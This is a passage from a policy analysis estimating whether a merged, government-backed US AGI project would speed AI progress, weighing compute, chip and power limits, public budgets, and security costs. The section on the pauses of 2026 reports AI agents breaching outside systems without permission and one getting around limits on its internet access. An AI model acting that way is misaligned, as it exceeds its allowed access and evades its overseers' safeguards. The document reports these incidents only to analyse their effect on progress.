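The formula with λ treats a merger as more of the same research, but rival laboratories may know different things. One might have better training data and another a more efficient model design, and a merged project could use both immediately. Suppose each of the four other laboratories has a secret method that cuts the compute needed for training by a fifth. If all four methods work together, the merged project needs only 41% as much compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, that saving equals about ten months of algorithmic progress, or five months of total progress. The gain would be smaller if some of the methods overlapped or did not work together.

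A merged project could also let the best researchers from all five laboratories choose its experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was only as good as the median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company. They estimate that a company with today's mix of talent would go about 2.5 times as fast if everyone matched its best people. A merger can't raise everyone to that level, and a merged project that kept only the strongest researchers would no longer have five times the staff.

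The larger training run might bring gains beyond those from the extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new methods work best at large scale, a project with larger runs would gain more from methods its researchers already know.

A government-backed project could also move chips from serving customers to research. If the laboratories had been using half of their chips for customers, the shift would double research compute on top of the merger's fivefold increase. At an exponent of 0.4, research would be 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.9 times. But customer sales help pay for the next generation of chips, so the project would need another source of money to keep growing.

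A merged project would probably do most of its automated research with copies of a single model, which could offset some of these gains. Five laboratories would use several different models, and one model might notice what another had missed. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that a lack of diversity would reduce the speed of fully automated research by between 5% and 72%. They compare against a varied group of human researchers, so the loss from replacing five models with one might be smaller.

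### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

The closest real precedent is Google's merger of two of its own laboratories. In April 2023 it combined Google Brain, its internal research group, with DeepMind, the London company it had bought in 2014. The new Google DeepMind released its first Gemini models about eight months later, in December. The merger did not stop the two groups from producing a major model, but nobody can know how quickly they would have done so separately. Google was also under pressure to respond to ChatGPT, and that pressure might have sped up its work even without a merger.

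Combining five rivals would be harder than Google's merger, because Google already owned both laboratories and their computing equipment. It didn't have to negotiate with outside shareholders or buy a competitor's chips. Google also trains its models on processors it designs, while several of its rivals rely heavily on Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt much of the software before a merged project could use all of its chips for the same work.

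## Whether a government adds resources that private capital does not

A merger redistributes chips that companies already own. A government could also pay for new ones, and Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. But private companies already spend so much on AI that shortages of chips, power and finished buildings limit them more than money does.

### Public and private budgets

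*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers to reach $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Most of it goes to AI. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as Berg and Ho's national project would spend in a year. In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the year's total for America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of GDP.

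Analysts expect the same four companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a note by the investment bank Jefferies summarized in 金融界's *杰富瑞* (2026) ("Jefferies"). Other forecasts cover different companies or kinds of spending. Moody's forecast appears in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), and the research firm TrendForce's appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman Sachs's appears in CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), and Gartner's appears in Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026).

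| Spending | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| Those four, Oracle and CoreWeave (Moody's) | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Nine American and Chinese cloud companies (TrendForce) | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| AI hardware and intellectual property, yearly rate in December (Goldman Sachs) | over $900 billion | $1.4 trillion |
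| AI servers worldwide (Gartner) | $528 billion | $957 billion |
| AI data centers worldwide, as projected in *AI 2027* | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| National project at NASA's peak share of GDP (Berg and Ho) | $244 billion | $244 billion |

Gartner's forecast allows the closest comparison with *AI 2027*, but it covers only servers. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data center's capital cost, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Dividing Gartner's figures by 0.8 gives total capital spending of about $660 billion for 2026 and $1.2 trillion for 2027, slightly more than *AI 2027* projected. Private investors are therefore financing a build-out of that size without public money, though higher prices account for some of the spending.

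Berg and Ho's project would add a third to what the four companies spend in 2026, and less than a quarter to what analysts expect them to spend in 2027. The trillions Congress would spend in Aschenbrenner's scenario would add more, but he doesn't say over how many years. The four companies alone are on course to spend almost $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined.

Even a huge public budget would give only a limited lead. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If a government matched all private spending and suppliers delivered twice as many chips, sales would be about nine months ahead of the trend. Under the rule that compute accounts for half of progress, this lead equals about four and a half months of total progress.

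### What limits chip output

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* projects that chips of a given size will become 1.35 times as powerful each year and that manufacturers will make 1.65 times as many. Annual production of computing power would therefore grow about 2.2-fold each year.

AI chips require three scarce inputs: processors printed on thin silicon discs called wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins each processor closely to stacks of that memory. TSMC does most of the wafer production and packaging, and the South Korean company SK Hynix is the largest supplier of high-bandwidth memory.

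Dean expected packaging and memory to set the limit. Manufacturers expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024, but the leading suppliers expected to expand only about 1.6-fold a year after that. He thought they would beat these plans and double capacity each year. He divided this growth factor of 2 by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory, and rounded the result from about 1.67 to 1.65.

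He didn't expect a shortage of wafers before 2028. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometer production in 2023, and some of those lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that AI's share would stay below about 40% through 2027 even if AI chip production doubled every year. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to slow annual growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold.

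Chip output has grown somewhat faster than Dean forecast. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If chips improved at Dean's rate, the number of chips produced, adjusted for size, grew about 1.85-fold a year. Dean's estimate of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 was close. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* and later estimated about 20 million.

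Wafers, however, became scarce sooner than Dean expected. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with Dean's 40%, which also included the older 5-nanometer lines. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was short of capacity for its two newest processes and for packaging.

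All three inputs have been in tight supply since 2023 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Components*). Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*), but it may now be easier to fix than the others. TSMC promises enough packaging for its customers (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and Intel is preparing to expand a competing method in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*). The memory shortage looks harder to fix because customers have already booked almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028 (Key4biz, citing Moody's).

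### Power and construction

Companies also need electricity to run the chips. Dean projects that American AI data centers will need 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about twice the 20 to 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects. The grid can't expand nearly that fast. In 2024 the typical large American power project waited 30 months for permission to connect and then took another 35 months to start operating. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, now take more than two years on average to arrive.

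Many developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power and works less well for sites that need gigawatts.

Construction delays have already held back spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. More money would not have solved Microsoft's problem that quarter, because it already had money it could not spend.

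### Why public money can raise prices

When suppliers can't produce more, an additional buyer mostly pushes up the price. Suppose a government adds $244 billion a year to the four companies' $730 billion, and the companies keep their budgets the same. If output is fixed, prices rise by a third. The government gets a quarter of the chips, and the companies get a quarter fewer than before. The government has in effect consolidated chips by outbidding the companies, which helps a national project but doesn't increase total compute.

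Higher prices usually bring out some extra supply. If total spending grows by a factor m, and each 1% rise in price increases output by e percent, then:

growth in output = m^(e / (1 + e))

Here m is 974 / 730, or about 1.33. The last column converts the extra output into months, using the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales.

| Extra output for each 1% rise in price (e) | Rise in prices | Rise in output | Months of normal growth |
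|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 21% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 16% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 10% | 21% | 2.5 |

The values of e are illustrative, and nobody has measured the right one for AI chips. The example also leaves out all other buyers, so the real effect on prices and output would be smaller.

Component prices are already rising under private demand. Gartner attributes part of the growth in server spending to rising memory prices, which it calls "memflation", and doesn't expect much relief before late 2027. Meta raised its spending forecast earlier in 2026 partly because of "higher component pricing", according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce also expects component costs to add to cloud companies' budgets. Memory's share of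 spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*, though newer chips also carry more memory.

Suppliers keep part of the money as profit. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC kept about two-thirds of its revenue after paying production costs. High profits encourage suppliers to build more factories, so extra spending eventually increases output. But most of that increase would come too late for a project that aims to finish within a year or two.

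### What only a state can supply

A government could also offer things that companies can't buy. The estimates below assume that it acts at the start of 2027.

| Measure | When it could first matter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in supply queues | Within months | Another buyer has to wait |
| Permits and land | 2028 to early 2029 | Equipment and chips may still be late |
| Taking over installed chips | Within months | Owners lose the use of them |
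| Moving wafers from phones to AI | Second half of 2027 | Few are left to move |
| Guaranteed demand for new factories | Late 2028 or later | Construction time |
| Replacing lost private investment | As soon as investment falls | Size of the public budget |

Priority orders would quickly speed up delivery of a few items. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028, so a company ordering now might wait until 2029. A priority order could get one site its turbines a year or more sooner. The law has less power over chip production, since TSMC makes most chips in Taiwan and SK Hynix makes memory in South Korea. Washington could more easily decide which of Nvidia's customers get their chips first.

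Permits take longer to have an effect because developers still have to build the data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project typically takes 24 months from approval to running chips, though the first phase of OpenAI's Abilene site took 13. At those speeds, sites approved in January 2027 would open between February 2028 and January 2029. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, yet projects there still take 22 months. These averages exclude permitting before construction, where a determined government might save more time.

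*AI 2027* and Berg and Ho describe a government consolidating computing power by forcing the reallocation of installed chips. A government could also try to shift production from other goods to AI. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to The Decoder, that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers used for smartphones would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. If AI takes 86% of all 3-nanometer wafers in 2027 without intervention, seizing the rest would increase its supply by only 16%. That equals two months of growth in chip sales, and only if there were enough memory and packaging to match. In 2026, when AI's share was about 60%, seizing the rest would have equaled almost seven months of growth.

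Higher memory prices have weakened demand for phones, and TSMC has already moved some of the freed capacity to AI. Because the market is well into this shift, a government order could do little more than finish it.

Guaranteed purchases like those of Operation Warp Speed could add capacity that companies would not build on their own. They might also be cheap, since TSMC's entire capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, about a quarter of what Berg and Ho's project would cost per year.

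But a new factory takes time. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer plant in Tainan that will start production in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) ("TSMC earnings call"). At the same pace, a factory backed by a guarantee signed in January 2027 would produce its first chips in the second half of 2028, after superintelligence arrives in either ending of *AI 2027*. TSMC also says it is already expanding at an unprecedented rate, with nearly 25 construction projects. And private buyers already make large commitments. Google alone has promised $924 billion in future purchases, including equipment and energy.

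Guarantees could matter more if AGI takes until about 2030. If they kept the number of chips growing 1.65-fold a year in 2028 and 2029, instead of Dean's 1.25-fold, output in 2029 would be 1.7 times as large, about 13 months ahead of the slower path. That would add roughly six months of total progress, before counting any speedup from AI research. This is the largest gain in this list that doesn't depend on a merger or a financial slump, but it assumes that factories, memory and power could all keep up.

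### If investors lose confidence

A government can also keep spending when investors won't. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). 金融界 reports that Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026.

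A slump is far from certain. Moody's thinks most of the large cloud companies can take on more debt, and it doesn't predict that demand will shrink in 2027. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in mid-2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

If the four companies spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, they would fall about $310 billion short of the forecast, and $244 billion of public money would fill nearly 80% of that gap. If they halved their spending, the same money would fill just over a third of the larger gap. The money would also buy more in a slump, because suppliers would have idle capacity and less power to raise prices. If a slump would otherwise stop chip sales from growing for a year, a government that fully replaced the lost investment would save that year of growth, or about six months of total progress.

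That speedup would occur only if private investment collapsed. Compared with today's forecasts, it would just prevent a delay. Congress would also have to approve the money quickly, when falling share prices might have made AI look like a bad investment.

### What a faster data center is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data center, which they value at about $10 billion over its life. They calculate that opening it a year late would cost $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of its electricity doubled and $338 million if it lost state tax incentives. For 10 gigawatts of such data centers, opening a year sooner would be worth about $54 billion. Supporters of state action can argue from this that governments control what companies need most, which is quick permits and grid connections. A developer can offer to pay twice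 as much for power and still have to wait for these, while officials can shorten the wait at little public cost.

The model also gives reasons to doubt that public money would speed up AI. Companies that lose over $500 million from a year's delay already have a strong reason to hurry, and a subsidy doesn't by itself provide electrical transformers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that subsidies must be very large to change where companies build, because most of the cost is computing equipment. Customers matter more, since 5% more revenue raises the data center's value by 8.5%, while a year's delay lowers it by about 5.5%. The researchers advise governments not to spend scarce public funds on such a profitable industry.

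These figures measure investors' returns and can't be converted directly into months of AI progress. If one site opens late, a company may install the chips elsewhere and lose little time. The model also relies mostly on public data and describes a site much smaller than those that train the leading models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want faster permits and grid connections mainly to keep data centers in democratic countries, and write that the overall build-out doesn't need to accelerate.

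## Security rules and government management as a brake

A government that merged AI laboratories or paid for their chips would probably also decide who could work on the project, where they worked and what information could leave the site. These rules can slow research even when they are justified. Aschenbrenner wants a government project largely for its security, so the measures he values most could offset some of the time the project saves.

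*AI 2027* includes many such measures, but it gives a percentage only for the last one in this table.

| Measure | How it slows research | Cost in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Some staff lose access or their jobs | "Only somewhat costly" |
| Closing data centers' outside links | Large files move slowly | "Relatively low penalty" |
| Dividing staff into closed groups | Fewer people hear each idea | No figure |
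| Defense procurement | Contracts take longer | Delays the Pentagon's use of AI, not research |
| Political approval | Decisions wait for a committee | No figure |
| Defending against cyberattacks | Staff recheck data and systems | 25%, later 40%, for China (including the attacks) |

### What tight security requires

*AI 2027* uses a security scale from RAND, an American policy research organization. In the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each can withstand. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs with up to $1,000, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders with up to $1 million. SL5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might spend $1 billion and employ 1,000 people.

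SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, regular inspections of devices, and random noise or time delays that hide what the chips are doing. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris (2025) quote a former Israeli intelligence operative who called SL5 "really hard" to achieve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements, calls for standards optimized for productivity, which suggests that a badly designed standard could slow research considerably.

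Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a method in a brief conversation. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, another supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that a thief would need to take about 2 terabytes a month to steal a model but only 1 kilobyte a month to steal useful methods. A project can protect its weights by guarding a few servers, but protecting its methods requires limiting what researchers tell one another.

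In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the highest security level. This would probably not be quick. Dean reports a poll that asked 27 people at a security workshop whether a government could bring a whole AI project to SL5 in under six months if it made AI security its top defense priority and spent over $100 billion. Only 22% thought it could, and 56% disagreed. Dean assumes that OpenBrain takes about a year to get from SL3 to SL5.

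### Why security costs OpenBrain so little

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's defense contract in May 2027 gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a security clearance. The government speeds up the process, and most employees get their clearances in time. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their access. The AI Futures Project considers this only somewhat damaging because AI already does so much of the work. Dean doesn't estimate the damage or explain why two months would be enough.

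The judgment is reasonable for mid-2027, when most of OpenBrain's staff are about to become unnecessary, but it would not hold for a project that began earlier. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an exponent of 0.32 for research labor, so if a third of the research staff had to leave, algorithmic research would be about 12% slower and total progress about 6% slower. A project with 24 months of work left would finish about a month and a half later. The delay would be longer if the best researchers were among those who left.

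OpenBrain also closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centers. A thief would then need over three months to copy Agent-3's 10 terabytes of weights unnoticed. That implies a rate below about 10 megabits a second, slower than many home internet connections. Researchers could probably work within such a limit because code and test results are small files.

However, after China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain keeps the connections between the data centers that train its models, adding monitoring and another layer of encryption. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that slowing these connections "would impede progress too much". The low penalty therefore depends on OpenBrain leaving out the security measure that would slow it most. A merged project that used its former rivals' data centers would need even more connections, unless it built one enormous site, as China does.

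OpenBrain's strictest security also comes too late to slow it down. Dean expects the security of its weights to reach SL5 around the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. He expects OpenBrain to move researchers to an isolated site and fully protect its methods only in 2028. By then, the number of people with access to important recent secrets has fallen from 2,000 to about 100. A company that imposed the same restrictions in 2026, before AI could replace the other 1,900 people, would slow down far more.

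The AI Futures Project doesn't say whether political control delays research in its scenario. After the American merger, the full Oversight Committee has to approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. In March 2028, its members argue over whether presidential candidates may use the AI as a campaign adviser.

### How much sabotage slows China

The scenario's only percentages for security costs also include the damage from cyberattacks.

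| Slowdown | August 2027 | December 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent, race ending | 10% | 40% | — |
| DeepCent, slowdown ending | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| OpenBrain, race ending | 3% | 5% | — |

A 25% slowdown turns three months of work into four, and a 40% slowdown turns it into five.

Dean bases the race-ending figures largely on a poll of ten people. They were asked how much better American AI would have to be at hacking for sabotage to add a month to the US lead within three months, a slowdown of about a third. Their answer was that it would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's advantage is fourfold in August and fiftyfold in December, so slowdowns of 10% and 40% are roughly consistent with the poll. His worked example is less careful, because it has China slowing OpenBrain by 10% in August when his own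 table lists 3%.

The poll doesn't support the 25% in the slowdown ending. By December the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, so neither side can gain much from hacking the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the 25% includes the threat of attacks as well as the attacks themselves. For example, DeepCent has to test its data many times in case someone has tampered with it. Precautions presumably account for much of the slowdown, so the 25% is the closest thing in *AI 2027* to an estimate of how much tight security slows a project. They write that OpenBrain's precautions slow it by less, but they don't say by how much.

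### How large a slowdown would cancel a merger

If a merger shortens the remaining work from T months to M, a slowdown of 1 − M/T cancels the gain. The table applies this formula to earlier estimates. The last two rows describe a fivefold merger in which ideas become harder to find, and leave out any benefit from a larger training run.

| Merger | Time left without it | Time left with it | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
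|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027, low estimate | 4 months | 3.6 months | 9% |
| *AI 2027*, August 2027, generous estimate | 4 months | 1.6 months | 60% |
| Two years from AGI, λ = 0.4 | 24 months | 19 months | 21% |
| Two years from AGI, λ = 0.7 | 24 months | 17 months | 29% |

If security slowed an American project as much as it slows DeepCent in December 2027, it would cancel the gain in two of the four cases and most of it in a third. This comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of a merger, because separate companies would also need more security as their models became more valuable, and only the slowdown beyond what those companies would face counts against the state project.

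Delays that depend on people, such as an inspection or a committee vote, also matter relatively more once AI has sped up research, because a merger may then save only days.

### The debate over a single project

Harris and Harris spent a year investigating how the United States could run a secure superintelligence project, interviewing more than 100 specialists. They want the government to build a new data center with security designed in from the start, and to make critical parts in America instead of buying them from China. They expect moving these supply chains to take years. If the government waited for every part, the security requirements alone could delay the project by more time than consolidation would save. They accept that a project in a race would have to trade some security for speed, and they describe temporary workarounds.

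They also argue that weak security could delay a project more than strong security would. Former special forces operators visited an American AI data center with them and judged that an attack costing no more than $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility. The site's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months, and perhaps a year. On those figures, a precaution that added a month to the project would save at least that much time on average if it removed at least a one-in-six chance of a six-month shutdown. Some precautions would add much less than a month, since one operator said that cheap additions to the building could block the simplest version of the attack.

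Harris and Harris rely on anonymous interviews, and their published report has many redactions, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. They show that tight security takes a long time to build, but they don't estimate how much it would slow researchers once it was in place. One former OpenAI researcher told them he thought the company avoided better security for fear of falling behind in the race to AGI. He called this a guess, but it fits *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's security team mostly can't introduce policies that would slow research.

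Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether merging projects would speed up American development. Forethought expects pooled compute to speed it up, but sees three effects that could slow it down: more bureaucracy, less innovation because fewer projects compete, and Chinese attempts to interfere, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. It concludes that the net effect is unclear. The paper, which Forethought describes as a rough research note, identifies the right considerations but doesn't estimate the effects or show which is largest.

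Forethought also questions how much security a merger would add. The government could require strong security at several companies, or help them provide it, without combining them. The companies would then face many of the same delays without gaining pooled chips. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, but it might attract more serious attacks.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the dangers of a race rather than its pace. They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a rival has strong reasons to stop the leader, and the race raises the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining democracy.

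They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Both countries would rather hold back together, and each races only because it doubts the other will hold back, so cooperation is possible if each can reassure the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. The argument is theoretical and gives no estimate in months, but it implies that a national project could provoke events that delay it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, warns that a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. Such a war would interrupt the chip supply that a merged project depends on.

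### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two American companies stopped some of their work after their AI agents entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

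Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. After an agent got around limits on its internet access on September 20, the company stopped the agent's training run. It then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date.

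The summer restrictions seem to have delayed OpenAI only slightly. They began after July 20, and the company started releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so they could have delayed that model by about six weeks at most. The delay was probably shorter, since other work continued. In the 24-month example with λ = 0.4, a merger saves five months, and it would take about ten complete two-week shutdowns to cancel that gain. An open-ended pause like the one in September could cause a much longer delay.

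These pauses are only a partial guide to what a state would do. Each company chose which work to stop and could restart it once its own managers were satisfied. A government project might need several agencies to agree, and officials could approve a restart more slowly if they feared blame for another incident, or more quickly if they feared losing to China. The companies also paused to contain their own AI, whereas clearances and isolated sites mainly protect against spies and would apply all the time.

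When OpenAI paused, its American competitors could keep working, so the pause might not delay the first AGI. If the government had merged those companies with OpenAI, the same pause would have stopped them all.

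## What the US government did in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026 the United States had not merged any of its leading AI companies, and Congress had not funded a crash program to build AGI. The government's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended such a program two years earlier. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. The Commission recommended that Congress fund AI, cloud and data center companies through multiyear contracts, and that "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" receive a DX priority rating.

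The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave no budget or deadline for the program and did not estimate how much time it would save. Its plan involved no merger. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. A DX rating for the whole industry would have helped AI companies get turbines and transformers ahead of other buyers, but not ahead of one another. A year later, its *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened instead with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions.

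The table lists the main federal measures that followed. The tax figure is an upper estimate, explained below.

| Measure | Date | What it moved | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | January 2025 | Private money | Up to $500 billion planned, none of it federal |
| Pentagon contracts | June and July 2025 | Money | Up to $800 million |
| Tax law | July 2025 | Money | Up to $78 billion in 2026, as deferred tax |
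| Permitting order | July 2025 | Land and power | Four federal sites at first |
| Stake in Intel | August 2025 | Money, some control | $8.9 billion |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Money, some computing | Over $5 billion from agencies |
| H200 exports | December 2025 | Chips, to China | Up to half of US sales volume |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Security and control | Voluntary commitments |
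| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Nothing yet | A report within 120 days |

### Stargate and the tax law

President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture, at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX said they would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank took charge of financing and OpenAI of operations. Trump offered to help with electricity, but the government put in no money, and construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024. Stargate therefore belongs in the private baseline for measuring any government speedup.

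The tax law of July 2025 did far more for AI companies' finances. It lets all businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. Under the old rules, a company that installed a server in 2026 could have deducted only about 36% that year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting the other 64% immediately lowers the company's first-year tax bill by about 13 cents for every dollar of equipment.

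Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If 80% of that goes to equipment in the United States and the companies have enough taxable profit, they keep about $78 billion more cash that year. They repay it in later years, when their deductions are smaller, so the law works like an interest-free loan. The true figure is lower because these companies also build abroad.

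### Permits and power

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. A House Republican Policy Committee memo lists the plan's aims as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies that guarantee it priority access to computing in a national emergency. This is close to the reallocation of compute in *AI 2027*, but the purpose is to keep military systems running during a war, and the companies would keep their chips.

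On the same day, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts. It tells agencies to shorten environmental reviews and open federal land to developers. The Department of Energy named four sites the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

The order has had little time to work. A data center approved the day after the order would open in July 2027 if it took the typical 24 months, or would have opened in August 2026 if it matched the pace of Abilene's first phase. Many projects on private land need few federal permits anyway.

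The government has also tried to keep more power on the grid. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which can generate about 1.4 gigawatts, to stay open past its planned closing date. The department cited the risk of regional shortages, not AI. The department's *Budget in Brief* (2026) requests $3.5 billion to upgrade power plants and transmission lines, using unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. At the cost per gigawatt that Berg and Ho assume for new gas plants, this would pay for about 3.2 gigawatts. American AI data centers are expected to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, before most of these upgrades could be finished.

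State governments can also slow AI development. Texas, which has some of the country's largest AI sites, paused grid approvals for data centers. The pause doesn't stop sites that are already connected, and some developers can generate their own power or build elsewhere. Suppose Texas would have hosted a fifth of new American capacity and the pause delayed all of it by six months. The average delay across the country would be 1.2 months. Under the rule that compute accounts for half of progress, this would set AI progress back by less than three weeks, which is longer than the low estimate of the time saved by the merger in *AI 2027*.

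### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and offered the same amount to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The companies were to develop prototypes for military and administrative work. The contracts are worth up to $800 million in total, about as much as the four largest cloud companies together spend on data centers and other assets in ten hours. The contracts made the Pentagon a customer of four competing laboratories but did not fund faster research at any of them.

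The government made its most serious threat against an AI company in a dispute over Anthropic's contract. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company drop these limits or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. The administration chose the label and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

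The episode is mixed evidence about nationalization. It shows that officials will consider using the DPA against a leading laboratory, and they did so about 18 months earlier than the White House does in *AI 2027*. But Hegseth wanted to control how the military could use an existing product. He did not ask for Anthropic's chips or staff, and the label pushed the company further from the government.

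In *AI 2027*, the merger is quick because the companies' leaders cooperate and don't sue. In this dispute, Anthropic sued over a much smaller demand. Companies might behave differently if they believed superintelligence was months away, but a forecast that relies on their cooperation should allow some time for lawsuits.

### Chip exports and equity stakes

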